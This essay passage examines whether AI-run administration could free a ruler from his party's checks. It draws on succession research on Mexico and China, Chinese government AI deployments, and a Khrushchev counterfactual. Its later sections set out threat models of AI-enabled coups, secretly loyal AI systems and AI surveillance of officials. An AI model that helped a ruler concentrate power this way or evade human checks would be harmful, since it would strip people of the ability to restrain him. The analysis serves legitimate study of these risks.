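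The pact did break over one succession. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, left the PRI after failing to open up how it chose its candidate, and ran against Salinas in 1988. Magaloni gives the official result as 50.7 percent for Salinas and 32.5 percent for Cárdenas. She is certain that the PRI committed fraud, and cites de la Madrid's memoirs, but she thinks the available evidence cannot show whether Salinas would have lost without it. The fraud may only have lifted him above 50 percent, which gave the PRI enough seats to ratify the election alone. De la Madrid left office on time that year, as the rule required, but the party cheated to install his chosen successor, so the rule protected members of the ruling group from one another and did very little for voters.

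### How often a party outlives its leader

Few ruling parties have matched Mexico's record. Meng showed that most do not outlive their founder, including many that other researchers had classed as leading single-party regimes. In her later book, she calls a change of leader peaceful if the old leader leaves and the new one takes over by regular means. By that standard, 44 percent of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful.

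The usual institutions do not explain the difference, because most dictatorships have them. Meng reports that autocracies in those years had a legislature 85 percent of the time, and 93 percent had a constitution. She compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single party, regular elections and a working legislature after independence. Tanzania also adopted a two-term limit, made the vice president the successor if the president died, and kept a stable cabinet of senior politicians. It has since changed leaders peacefully five times under the same party, most recently in 2021, when the vice president took over after the president died. Guinea's founding president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, had no term limit and no clear succession rules, and he shuffled his defense ministers often. When he died in 1984, army officers seized power before a successor was chosen, and they dissolved the party.

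Meng concludes that rules bind a leader only if they shift power to particular people, such as a vice president or defense minister, around whom others can rally. Mexico fits this only partly. It had abolished the vice presidency in 1917, and presidents hid their choice of successor for as long as possible so that nobody could rally around the successor. This made the president stronger during his term, but the term limit still held. Although politicians had no known successor to rally around, they all knew years in advance the date when control of the army and appointments would pass to someone else.

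Magaloni used data on autocracies from 1950 to 2000 to measure how long regimes lasted. She separated parties with a monopoly from "hegemonic" parties such as the PRI, which allowed opponents to run but kept winning.

| Type of regime | Share surviving beyond 10 years | Time until half had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Single party | 95 percent | About 30 years |
| Hegemonic party | Close to 75 percent | About 20 years |
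| Military | Under 10 percent | 5 years |

The hegemonic parties were less durable, although in her theory their members have more leverage over the leader. An election that lets a discontented minister leave can also end the party's rule, so the features that restrain a leader may conflict with those that keep a regime in power.

Magaloni's yearly figures look worse for single-party regimes. On average, 95 percent of them stayed the same type from one year to the next, and at that rate only about 60 percent would remain after ten years (0.95^10). The gap probably arises because the risk was not steady. Few of these regimes ended in their first decade, and many then became hegemonic-party regimes in the 1990s. A fifty-year average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

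*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, a 2020 article by Mila Versteeg, Anne Meng and colleagues, measures how often presidents obey term limits, which the figures above do not. It covers presidents since 2000, in both democracies and autocracies. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power, and most of them succeeded. They usually changed the constitution or had it reinterpreted, and hardly any ignored it. Some tried to install a placeholder, as Calles had done. The attempts that failed mostly met resistance from the public or the president's own allies, while courts seldom stopped a determined president. Presidents thus fairly often respect their limits without a fight, but a written limit gives little protection once a president decides to challenge it.

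### Leaders who found their own parties

Meng's finding about founding leaders raises the question of whether a party that a leader creates for himself is weaker from the start. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers every autocratic ruling party from 1940 to 2015, shows that sitting dictators created only a minority of them. Many parties therefore had some independence before the dictator took power, though they did not necessarily keep it.

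The most detailed evidence on leaders' own parties comes from elected governments. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, scored the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten items. Eight record the leader's career before the election, such as whether he had founded the party that backed him, held office for it or served in it for years, so his conduct in power could not have influenced them. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person and how far the government presents its leader as extraordinary.

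The two most informative items were founding a party and length of experience in an established one. Personalism rose by about 1.2 percent with each further year in office among leaders who had founded their parties, but did not rise among leaders whom an existing party had picked. Frantz and colleagues explain that politicians in a new party find it harder to organize against the leader because they have not worked together for long. These politicians also owe him their careers and could rarely win without him.

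Democratic erosion, which Frantz and colleagues define as a fall of at least 10 percent from the level of democracy a leader inherited, occurred under 8.9 percent of the leaders who had founded their parties and 2.9 percent of the others. Democracy collapsed, through either a power grab by the leader or a coup, under 12.5 percent of the founders and 3.9 percent of the others. Some of this gap exists because founders tend to win in young democracies with weak parties. After allowing for the age of the democracy and for lasting differences between countries, Frantz and colleagues still found that a rise of one standard deviation in personalism added about 1.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of erosion. However, there were few cases, with all the erosion occurring under only 27 leaders.

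The same report links personalism to digital repression, in which a government monitors, censors or shuts down social media, filters the internet or builds platforms it controls. To see which came first, Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression in one year predicted personalism in the next, given how personalist the leader already was, and then ran the test in reverse. Repression predicted later personalism, but they found no evidence that personalism predicted later repression. The result held when they allowed for longer delays, country-specific trends and more than a dozen other factors. The link was strongest in democracies less than ten years old and in some of the oldest. It did not explain Turkey or Venezuela, possibly because their leaders had concentrated power before the data on digital repression began.

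One reason for the finding could be that a leader who can silence critics online controls how the public sees him, which makes it harder for colleagues to challenge him. But only the two expert ratings in the measure can change while a leader is in office, and only the rating of how the government presents its leader changes every year. Frantz and colleagues warn that this rating may not be independent of digital repression. A government that removes criticism from the internet leaves mostly praise, which experts may then score as personalism. The finding also concerns filters and shutdowns in democracies, so it is weak evidence about what AI would do inside a ruling party like China's.

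### Free riding, and what the numbers leave out

Free riding is hard to detect in this kind of data. Meng reports 236 successful and 235 failed coups in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014, but the count does not show why officers acted in some years and held back in others. Suppose that armies attempted fewer coups where the ruling party was strong. Officers might be free riding, leaving the risk of removing a leader to the party. They might also distrust the party's leaders and hold back, even if willing to take the risk, because they expect those leaders to turn on them afterwards. Or a strong party may be better at watching the army.

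If free riding is what stops a leader's enemies from acting, they might act once they settled who would go first, but distrust would keep them apart even then. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he has shared power widely. Counting the ministries or committee seats that others hold would then overstate how well they could restrain him.

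Researchers often count in country-years (one country in one year), which makes the evidence look larger than it is. Mexico from 1934 to 2000 supplies more than sixty, but they record one bargain that held, and each year depended on the one before. Coup data include attempts but leave out plans that officials abandoned or never dared to mention. They also cannot record a president who considered staying on and decided that his ministers would not allow it, as may have happened with Alemán.

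Even a clear correlation between term limits and restraint would not show that the limits caused the restraint. If weak leaders accept limits and strong ones refuse them, as Meng's earlier work on Africa suggests, leaders with term limits would show more restraint even if the limits had no effect. Comparing countries with and without limits cannot settle this unless researchers can also measure how strong each leader was when he accepted the limit. Cárdenas is useful evidence because he was strong by 1940 and left office anyway.

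Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) also point out that fixed regime labels hide the gradual concentration of power in one person. A data set that records China as a party regime in both 2005 and 2025 does not capture most of what happened in between. Meng's 2020 book groups twentieth-century China with Mexico as dictatorships run by rules and describes China's state constitution as standing above the leader, although the legislature had removed the presidential term limit from that constitution in 2018.

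## What AI does in Chinese party and government offices

Some Chinese local governments were using large language models, AI systems that read and write text, before 2025. Many more rushed to install them early that year, soon after the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download. By 2026 some offices had moved on to AI agents, which break a task into steps and carry it out by operating other software. Officials use these systems mainly to sort complaints, answer routine questions, check application forms and write first drafts. Party inspectors also have data-matching programs that search for signs of corruption, which they began testing more than ten years ago. In most published accounts an official still approves the result, but nearly all of them come from the governments that bought the systems or the companies that sold them, and independent studies are rare.

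### Answering the public and drafting documents

In Shenzhen, Longgang district connected R1 to its computer systems in early February 2025 so that more than 20,000 civil servants could use it, according to the city's official website, Shenzhen Government Online. On February 18 Futian, the central district, introduced 70 "AI employees", each a DeepSeek-based program for a particular office job. China Daily reported that they had cut the time for audits by 90 percent, with error rates below 5 percent. *China welcomes its new 'AI civil servants', but not everyone is happy* (Cai, 2025) reports that many government workers feared for their jobs. Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian's digital services bureau, replied that the tools cannot make decisions independently. According to Human Resources Online, he added that each has a human supervisor who "assumes full responsibility for their actions".

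By June 2026 Futian had 43 kinds of digital employee, according to 宋, 林 and 党 (2026), in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线*. Because this number counts kinds of tool, it does not show whether the district has more or fewer tools than the 70 it started with. District rules, the first of which date from September 2024, restrict the tools to supporting work and list what they may not do. Each tool has a "guardian" from the permanent staff, and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. The district claims these savings:

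| Task | Time before | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a work order | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Suggesting how to handle an incoming document | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| First draft of meeting minutes | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Report on a group of similar complaints | About two weeks | One day |

Nobody outside the district has checked these figures. The time given for the minutes covers only the first draft, and an official who checks that draft carefully against a long meeting still needs much of the time saved. The figures for how long tasks took before AI are also uncertain. *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (Chen, 2026) reports that sorting and analyzing complaints by hand used to take up to a month, twice as long as in the table.

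宋 and colleagues also report that Futian's officials have handled 2.02 million reported problems and closed every one on time. But only about 70 percent of the people they called back were satisfied, up from 48 percent. The gap between the deadline record and residents' satisfaction fits Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt's observation that Chinese officials produce the numbers their superiors want.

In March 2026 Futian rebuilt its tools on a version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent then very popular in China. Applicants changing a health permit had previously waited up to a working day for an official to check their papers. The agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an advisory opinion within minutes. Chen's account relies heavily on Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist at the company that supplies the agents, whose talk of "exponential growth in capability" is best read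 as advertising.

Shenzhen's public hotline receives about 60,000 calls a day, and dispatchers have to assign each request to one of more than 4,000 categories. According to Ma Jiangbo's commentary *大变局！铁饭碗迎来新挑战* (2026), an AI system recommends a category with 95 percent accuracy and a dispatcher approves it. Ma gives no source for the accuracy figure. If it is right, and each call produces one request, about 3,000 recommendations a day are wrong, so dispatchers need to check every recommendation before approving it. Ma also reports that new dispatchers now handle 1.73 times as many requests a day as before, which leaves them less time for each.

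Other governments have started to buy shared platforms. On August 18, 2026, Guangdong announced that it would offer WorkBuddy, an office agent made by the internet company Tencent, to civil servants throughout the province, starting with trials later that month. According to am730's *騰訊WorkBuddy接入廣東政務系統 能輔助起草公文及報告*, the agent can open only files that its user is already allowed to open, and the system records every operation. It can check maternity allowance claims in batches, but an official has to confirm the results before they go to the health insurance system. Shanghai's tender for shared government agents has a budget of almost 66 million yuan and runs to the end of 2027.

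A few systems may already handle small matters without human approval. In the Qiaokou district of Wuhan, grid workers, who each look after a small part of a neighborhood, type in residents' requests. An AI agent then writes a reply, classifies the request and sends it to the right office. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地* (2026) mentions no further approval, but it describes the process in one sentence and may have omitted a step.

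National figures on government use of AI are vague. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run research institute CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed before R1 appeared. A December 2025 report by CAICT and Peking University described government AI agents as moving from proof of concept to wider use. Official lists also mix working systems with plans. For example, Shenzhen's list of government AI uses includes a legal assistant for some 500,000 people involved in labor disputes, and describes the benefits the city expects once it has built the system.

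### Checking up on officials

The best-documented attempt to supervise Chinese officials by computer is a system its researchers called Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the party's internal control bodies, and between 2012 and 2019 inspectors used it in 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country. Stephen Chen described the results in a 2019 South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, which relies mostly on unnamed researchers and local inspectors.

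Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 central and local databases to find warning signs, such as an unusual rise in an official's savings or a relative who bought a car or bid for a government contract. It estimated how likely corruption was and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level. It could also compare sources to find invented data, and use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road that the government had paid for. Inspectors spent many hours labeling suspicious patterns in old data to train the program to recognize them.

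By 2019 Zero Trust had helped inspectors catch 8,721 officials for embezzlement, nepotism and similar offenses. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over about the same period the authorities disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, so the system helped catch roughly 0.6 percent of them.

Several places in Hunan, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, had stopped using the program. One researcher said that local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Some officials objected that no law or regulation authorized a computer to open sensitive databases. An inspector in Xiushui county, Jiangxi, told Chen that no officials wanted to hand over the data, though they usually did under some pressure. The program also explained its conclusions poorly, so inspectors had to investigate again before they could act. Zhang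 Yi, an inspector in Ningxiang, said his office used the results only for reference and people always made the final decision. The researchers had deliberately chosen poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials, but they still saw little hope of extending the trials nationwide.

The party leadership has since taken up the idea. In January 2025 Xi Jinping asked the party's discipline commission to add to its anti-corruption tools, and the commission endorsed the use of big data. That month inspectors in Zhejiang detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after an AI system flagged several public tenders. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, state television reported that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption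 in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) also describes the case, but it is a machine-written summary of news reports and adds no independent confirmation. In January 2026 the commission's annual plenum promised further use of technology under legal rules, as Yang (2026) reported in China Daily.

One televised success does not show how many alerts were false. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, accepts that tools such as DeepSeek are making the campaign more efficient but is concerned about the ethics. Nobody has published the figures needed to measure the gain. The tender system solves a real problem, since a local inspector told state television that his office could not look at every project, but it only suggests where to look. Party leaders still decide whether inspectors may investigate a provincial governor.

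### Party branches and study apps

The party's best-known software for its own members is Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that the Central Propaganda Department launched in January 2019. Its name is a pun, since *xuexi* means "study" and can also be read as "study Xi". Members earn points by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes on Xi's ideas. State media claimed more than 100 million registered users within a few months. Many party branches set daily targets and compared members' scores, so some members ran scripts to collect points for them. Superiors could use the app to check who had logged in, but not whether members had learned anything or were loyal.

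Branches also use "smart party-building" platforms to record attendance at meetings and payment of dues. This is mostly ordinary record-keeping, and the branch secretary still calls the meetings and recommends new members. In July 2022 a state-backed AI institute in Hefei announced equipment that it said could read facial expressions and brain waves to judge how attentively party members followed political lessons. It deleted the announcement after public criticism, and there is no good evidence that branches adopted the equipment.

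The party recognizes that such apps can create pointless work. In December 2023 its internet commission issued opinions against "formalism at the fingertips". The opinions discourage compulsory check-ins and rankings by points. If a branch drops the rankings, its superiors lose much of the information they could have collected about members.

### What the central rules allow

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through the economy and society. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for AI to play a clearly larger role in public governance by 2027. The percentages are not quotas for government offices, but local leaders who have to report progress may treat them that way.

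On October 10, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency issued more specific rules, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guidelines suggest 13 uses, from answering questions and drafting documents to predicting market risks, helping law enforcement and assessing policies. Counties should normally use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Departments must keep logs and audit them, label AI-generated content and keep state secrets out of unclassified models. They are also told to avoid "digital formalism", such as forcing staff to use AI or collecting the same data twice.

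The guidelines require AI to remain "supportive", but they do not appear to require an official to read a model's replies to the public. Departments must choose reasonable safeguards, and manual review is one option alongside automatic filtering and comparing the answers of several models. The guidelines also encourage departments to experiment with agents. The Cyberspace Administration tells departments to assign safety duties to everyone involved, from those who process data to those who use the system, but does not specify which official answers for a wrong decision. Futian's rule that every tool has a guardian is clearer about who is responsible.

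In May 2026 three agencies issued a further document on AI agents, reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, it defines agents as systems with autonomous capabilities, including decision-making. A University of Hong Kong summary lists e-government and the judiciary among the document's 19 priority areas. Central policy therefore encourages government offices to use software that it defines as able to make decisions, while the 2025 rules still allow AI only a supporting role.

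Rules also work only if officials follow them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance and prediction systems in six countries, including the platform that police use in Xinjiang to identify suspects. It found that weak compliance by users, which made human oversight ineffective, was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices. The study relied on public documents and did not cover ordinary office software, but a dispatcher who has to approve recommendations all day has similar reasons to stop reading them.

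### Whether official posts have disappeared

The Chinese government had more than 50 million people on its payroll in 2016, according to state media, and some analysts put the number at over 64 million. The mainland authorities do not appear to have published how many posts have been lost to AI. The main recent cut came in the reorganization of March 2023, which reduced the staff quotas of central government departments by 5 percent, let the provinces set their own reductions, and required none from counties and townships. DeepSeek's R1 came out almost two years later, so it cannot have caused this cut. There is also little sign of automation in recruitment so far. The national civil service examination offered about 39,700 posts for 2025 and 38,100 for 2026, a fall of 4 percent.

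Local governments also have reasons unrelated to AI to leave posts empty, because their income from land sales has fallen sharply since 2021. An office that loses staff to a budget cut and then buys software to manage the remaining work may later credit the software with the savings.

Hong Kong, which has its own civil service, has published clearer figures. According to am730's report on the city's civil service secretary, the government is cutting 2 percent of posts a year over two financial years, about 10,000 in total, by deleting vacancies and transferring staff rather than dismissing anyone. It is also introducing 30 AI projects to improve efficiency. But the government set the target in its February 2025 budget, while trying to reduce a deficit, so departments would have had to cut the posts even without AI. Ma reports that 57 percent of the posts due to go in 2026–27 are junior and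 only 3 percent are senior, so even where the authorities connect job cuts with AI, the cuts affect few officials with real influence.

### Informants and party members

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, found that Chinese surveillance depends more on people than on machines. Central data are secret, so for *The Sentinel State* (2024) he used local government reports, police publications, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents. He describes a fairly small political police force that can call on millions of informants, roughly 1 percent of the population by his estimate. This is possible because the party has members and officials in universities, village committees, delivery companies and monasteries who can report on colleagues and neighbors. Cameras and phone tracking help, but people still have to choose whom to watch, visit them, and persuade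 or frighten them.

The party also divides surveillance work among several agencies so that none becomes strong enough to threaten its leaders. In Pei's account, this division reflects the same fear that led Stalin's heirs to arrest Beria.

Local governments are handing more of their monitoring and sorting to machines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated CAICT's report, notes that many of the local governments using large models before R1 focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. Examples from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. In Futian, cameras in older housing areas can now detect nine kinds of risk, including crowds, and drones flew 13,972 patrols in 2025 and raised 507 alerts. Software that groups similar complaints can also reveal a shared grievance before residents organize a protest. People's Daily's *China harnesses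 AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes a new agent for a Shanghai subdistrict that answers by voice and provides a map of local security.

None of this seriously weakens Pei's finding. People still have to respond to a drone's alert, and the Wuhan agent starts only after a grid worker has heard a resident's request and typed it in. Language models can process thousands of complaints that people previously had to read, but they have no access to a conversation in a dormitory unless someone reports or records it. It would be stronger evidence against Pei if a district dismissed most of its informants and grid workers and kept the same degree of control. So far, Chinese governments have mostly given these people new tools.

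### How long an agent can work alone

AI-run administration would require systems that reliably complete long tasks without help. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Progress has been extremely fast, but most of these tasks involve programming, where a test can show whether the result works. A system that fails half the time also cannot be left to decide benefit claims.

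Reports from Chinese workplaces are more cautious. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a state industrial institute, told Xinhua in November 2026 that agents were still not stable enough over long tasks for use in core business processes. The same article cites a KPMG survey in which 88 percent of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24 percent had earned a return on the investment. This evidence concerns companies rather than government offices, and the companies may be slow to reorganize around a technology that works.

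Small error rates also add up over a long procedure. If an agent handles each step of a 20-step case correctly 99 percent of the time and nobody corrects its errors, only about 82 percent of cases will be error-free (0.99^20). At 95 percent per step, it is 36 percent. Officials can catch many of these errors, but then the office still needs officials. If better models reach 99.9 percent per step, about 98 percent of cases will be error-free, and an office might reasonably check only a sample.

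On this evidence, AI could do most of the drafting and sorting in a well-equipped Chinese office within a few years, and it already does much of this work in Shenzhen. Reporting will take longer, because an agent that summarizes false figures from a county produces a false summary. Comparing sources, as Zero Trust did, would expose some of the lies. Deciding cases and supervising officials are furthest from automation, because they need both reliable systems and leaders who will act on an alert against someone powerful.

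The United Arab Emirates is trying to automate its government faster than China is. Abu Dhabi, the largest of its seven emirates, published a strategy in January 2025 that budgets 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to automate all government processes by 2027 and introduce more than 200 AI applications. In June 2025 the federal government announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. These are official targets, and a small, rich state with a young bureaucracy can probably come closer to meeting them than China could. But the country has no political parties, and the people best able to restrain a ruler are members of the ruling families, whose influence does not come from office work.

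## The argument that AI would remove the party's hold on a ruler

The argument that AI could free a leader from his party assumes that a ruler has to respect the people he needs in order to govern. If software did their work, he could govern without them and would have less reason to keep his promises about terms of office, posts or shared decisions. The argument concerns a later stage, AI-run administration, in which the systems would do most of the work without an official's approval. In the Chinese offices that use AI most heavily, an official usually still approves the result.

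Researchers developed this argument for states in general, often with democracies in mind, and say little about ruling parties. Applying it to a Central Committee requires several more steps, some with much better evidence than others.

### Governing without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, made the case most directly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many helpers, including soldiers to carry out the coup and officials to run the state afterwards, and these people can refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, developers could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful tools for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves.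 Replacing soldiers and officials best fits a party leader, who already holds office legally and only has to make his subordinates dispensable.

Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that large projects have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such projects have to persuade their staff that the project is good, or at least acceptable, and an AI workforce would remove that need. Strikes would also lose their force, because people would no longer have valuable work to withhold. Hadshar's argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level.

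*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political problems that rapid AI progress could cause, argues that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state, and would need it less if AI loyal to them did that work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. They argue that governments have served human needs largely because they depended on people for taxes, soldiers and administration. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services, whose members can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand by while others do. Ordinary officials also use some discretion in applying the rules. AI systems, if their owners can control them, would not act on personal convictions or build up independent power. This would make them attractive to rulers, and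 governments would also have reason to adopt them to save money and keep up with rival states.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison also suggests a limit to the argument, because rulers of oil states still share the money with their elites and armies, and so evidently still need their support.

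Davidson and colleagues fear that a person will use AI to take power, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general, politicians included, will lose influence over governments that AI runs. A party leader would gain from the first development and might lose from the second. The second is also harder for a party to resist because it is gradual. A Central Committee can vote on a proposal to repeal a term limit, but it has no obvious occasion to object when ministries buy software one at a time, each for a good reason. Xi Jinping gathered his chairmanships in much the same way, and no colleague could identify the point at which he had too many.

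### From the state to the party

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites Svolik on the two main dangers to authoritarian governments, revolution from below and a palace coup from within. The paper is mostly about government surveillance of the public. A party that restrains its leader is closer to the second danger, and AI's effect on such a party depends on what the leader's own officials do for him.

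A provincial secretary reports to the capital, turns central policy into local orders, distributes money and checks on subordinates. If AI did most of this, the province could run without him even if he kept his title. The leader would also have a freer choice of secretary. In a survey of research on nondemocratic governments, Sonin (2026) explains dictators' appointment of loyalists to posts that require competence as a way to stay in power. This normally makes government worse. If software supplied the competence, a leader could appoint loyal but mediocre secretaries with little harm to how the provinces were run.

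A secretary's refusal to cooperate would then harm the leader less. In the example from Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler needed allies to supply 20 percent of all power. If he personally commanded systems that supplied that share, he would need no allies.

AI-run administration would probably also have fewer posts for building a following or rewarding loyalty. In the Mexican example, Magaloni's formula gave a career a value of about 33 for a politician with an even chance of a rewarding post in each period, compared with 20 for rebelling. If automation reduced his chance to 30 percent, his career would be worth (0.3 × 0.9 × 4) / 0.055, or 19.6, and he would do slightly better by rebelling.

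But the figure of 20 was based on a rebel winning 40 percent of the time. If automation also halved his chance of winning, rebelling would bring 20 − 20 = 0, and the leader would have to give him almost nothing to keep him quiet. The order of events therefore matters, because a leader who abolishes posts while he still depends on the people in them creates enemies who can hurt him, as Khrushchev did when he split the provincial committees.

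The leader would also depend less on officials for information. Reports on a province now mostly pass through the people who run it. An independent press could expose their failures, but dictators restrict it and, as Sonin notes, give up some bureaucratic efficiency by doing so. AI systems that read payments, land records and satellite images directly could make up for part of this loss, though false entries would still mislead them. Politburo members who no longer wrote or read the reports would know less than the leader, so their meetings would do less to keep him in check.

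Finally, software could monitor the officials' contacts with one another. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes two kinds of error in such systems. False alarms overload the security services, and people learn that obedience does not keep them safe. If the operators adjust the system to raise fewer alarms, it misses real opponents, and the regime believes it is safer than it is.

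Missing plotters and flagging innocent members would both matter on a Central Committee. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of its 200 members are plotting, and that software flags 90 percent of plotters and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 plotters and 9 or 10 innocent members (190 × 0.05 = 9.5), so about half the alerts would be wrong. Arresting everyone flagged would break up the plot, but it would also frighten the remaining 180 or so members. However, a leader may not need accurate alerts. Members who believe that software records every visit and call will make fewer of them, and so will have fewer chances to start a plot.

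### An invented committee of 200

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these changes could combine. Each of a committee's 200 members runs 0.5 percent of the administration. When the leader breaks a rule, members can resist by stopping the work they control, and they succeed if at least half of the whole administration stops. Each member resists with probability 0.6, independently of the others.

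Without automation, 100 members have to resist for the protest to succeed. On average 120 do, and the chance that at least 100 do is 99.8 percent. If AI does a share *a* of every member's work and keeps running during the protest, each member can stop only 0.5 × (1 − *a*) percent of the administration, so the number who must resist rises to 100 / (1 − *a*). If AI does a fifth of the work, 125 members must resist, just above the average of 120, and the chance of success falls to about 26 percent. If it does a quarter, 134 must resist and the chance is about 2.5 percent. If it does more than half, resistance fails even if all 200 members take part.

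The leader gains 10 if he gets away with breaking the rule and loses 30 if the committee stops him. If *s* is the chance that resistance succeeds, his expected gain from breaking the rule is 10 × (1 − *s*) − 30 × *s*, which is positive when *s* is below 25 percent. When AI does exactly a fifth of the work, resistance is just likely enough to succeed that he obeys. With slightly more automation, 126 members have to resist, their chance of success falls to about 21 percent, and he breaks the rule. When AI does a quarter of the work, his expected gain from breaking it is about 9.

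Officials' willingness to resist matters as much as automation. Even without AI, if each member resisted with probability 0.45 instead of 0.6, their chance of success would drop from 99.8 percent to about 9 percent. Xi's colleagues accepted his third term while officials still ran the offices, so a leader can escape his party's rules without AI.

The model's least realistic assumption is that members choose independently. Officials watch one another, and a breach of the rules tends to look clear or doubtful to all of them at once. Suppose instead that conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and that each member resists with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.4 in bad ones, so the average is still 0.6.

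| Share of work done by AI | Members who must resist | Chance of success, independent choices | Chance of success, linked choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.8 percent | 50 percent |
| One fifth | 125 | 26 percent | 50 percent |
| One quarter | 134 | 2.5 percent | 50 percent |
| One third | 150 | Below 0.01 percent | 48 percent |
| Two fifths | 167 | Practically zero | 6 percent |
| More than half | More than 200 | Zero | Zero |

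Linked choices make resistance much less certain when officials do all the work, because it fails whenever conditions are bad. But automation weakens resistance less, because about 160 members resist in good conditions, which leaves a large margin. With linked choices, the leader obeys until AI does about three eighths of the work, rather than a fifth. If all 200 members always acted together, resistance would succeed 60 percent of the time until AI did more than half the work, and never after that.

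The results also depend on how much of the administration has to stop. If stopping a third were enough, then with independent choices the leader would obey until AI did about 47 percent of the work. But the model holds members' willingness to resist constant, which probably makes resistance look stronger than it would be. If members can work out that resistance has a 2.5 percent chance of success, fewer than the assumed 60 percent are likely to join, so the real decline could be steeper than the one in the table.

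In this model, a party's hold on its leader can stay almost intact for some time as automation increases, then disappear over a narrow range. Neither the committee nor the leader would know in advance where that range lies.

### October 1964 with AI-run administration

The plot against Khrushchev is a useful test of the argument because it consisted of separate tasks, some of them office work. Suppose that in 1964 AI systems had run the Soviet administration, kept complete records and obeyed the First Secretary, and that the same people had held the same grievances. Whether a leader could keep such systems under his own control is a separate question.

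Brezhnev and Podgorny first had to sound out members of the Central Committee in private conversations, which no office system would have recorded. Software that compared diaries and journeys might have shown that both men were seeing a lot of provincial leaders, but that was part of their job as party secretaries. AI would have helped Khrushchev little at this stage.

The plotters also needed Semichastny, the KGB chairman, to stay silent. His silence would not have protected them if reports of disloyalty had gone straight to Khrushchev. AI would probably have helped Khrushchev most by letting him check the warning his son received in September against the movements of the men it named. But he dismissed the warning at first, and more information would have helped only if he had been suspicious enough to look at it.

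To summon the Central Committee on October 12, staff had to contact members across the country and arrange their travel, and none of the staff told Khrushchev. An automated office would have recorded each message and booking, and might have blocked any summons he had not approved. With a warning from the system, Khrushchev would have had a night to react before his flight to Moscow. The plotters would have had to use couriers or bring in fewer members.

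AI's effect on the army is harder to judge. Khrushchev could already give orders directly to the troops. Automated communications would have carried his orders past the defense minister's staff, but officers would still have had to decide whether to obey, as would the guards whom Semichastny replaced at the airport.

Khrushchev's isolation after the Presidium meeting would have been much less effective if AI systems that obeyed him had run the administration. With a working connection to them, he could have canceled the plenum, closed the plotters' accounts and announced their dismissal without any official's help. In reality, even with a working telephone, he would have reached mostly people who had joined the plot or would have waited to see who won.

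If AI had run the Soviet ministries in 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues would still have attacked him to his face, and the plenum would still have dismissed him by the party's own procedure. But the dismissal took effect because officials across the country began to obey Brezhnev. Automated ministries would have kept carrying out Khrushchev's orders until somebody changed their instructions.

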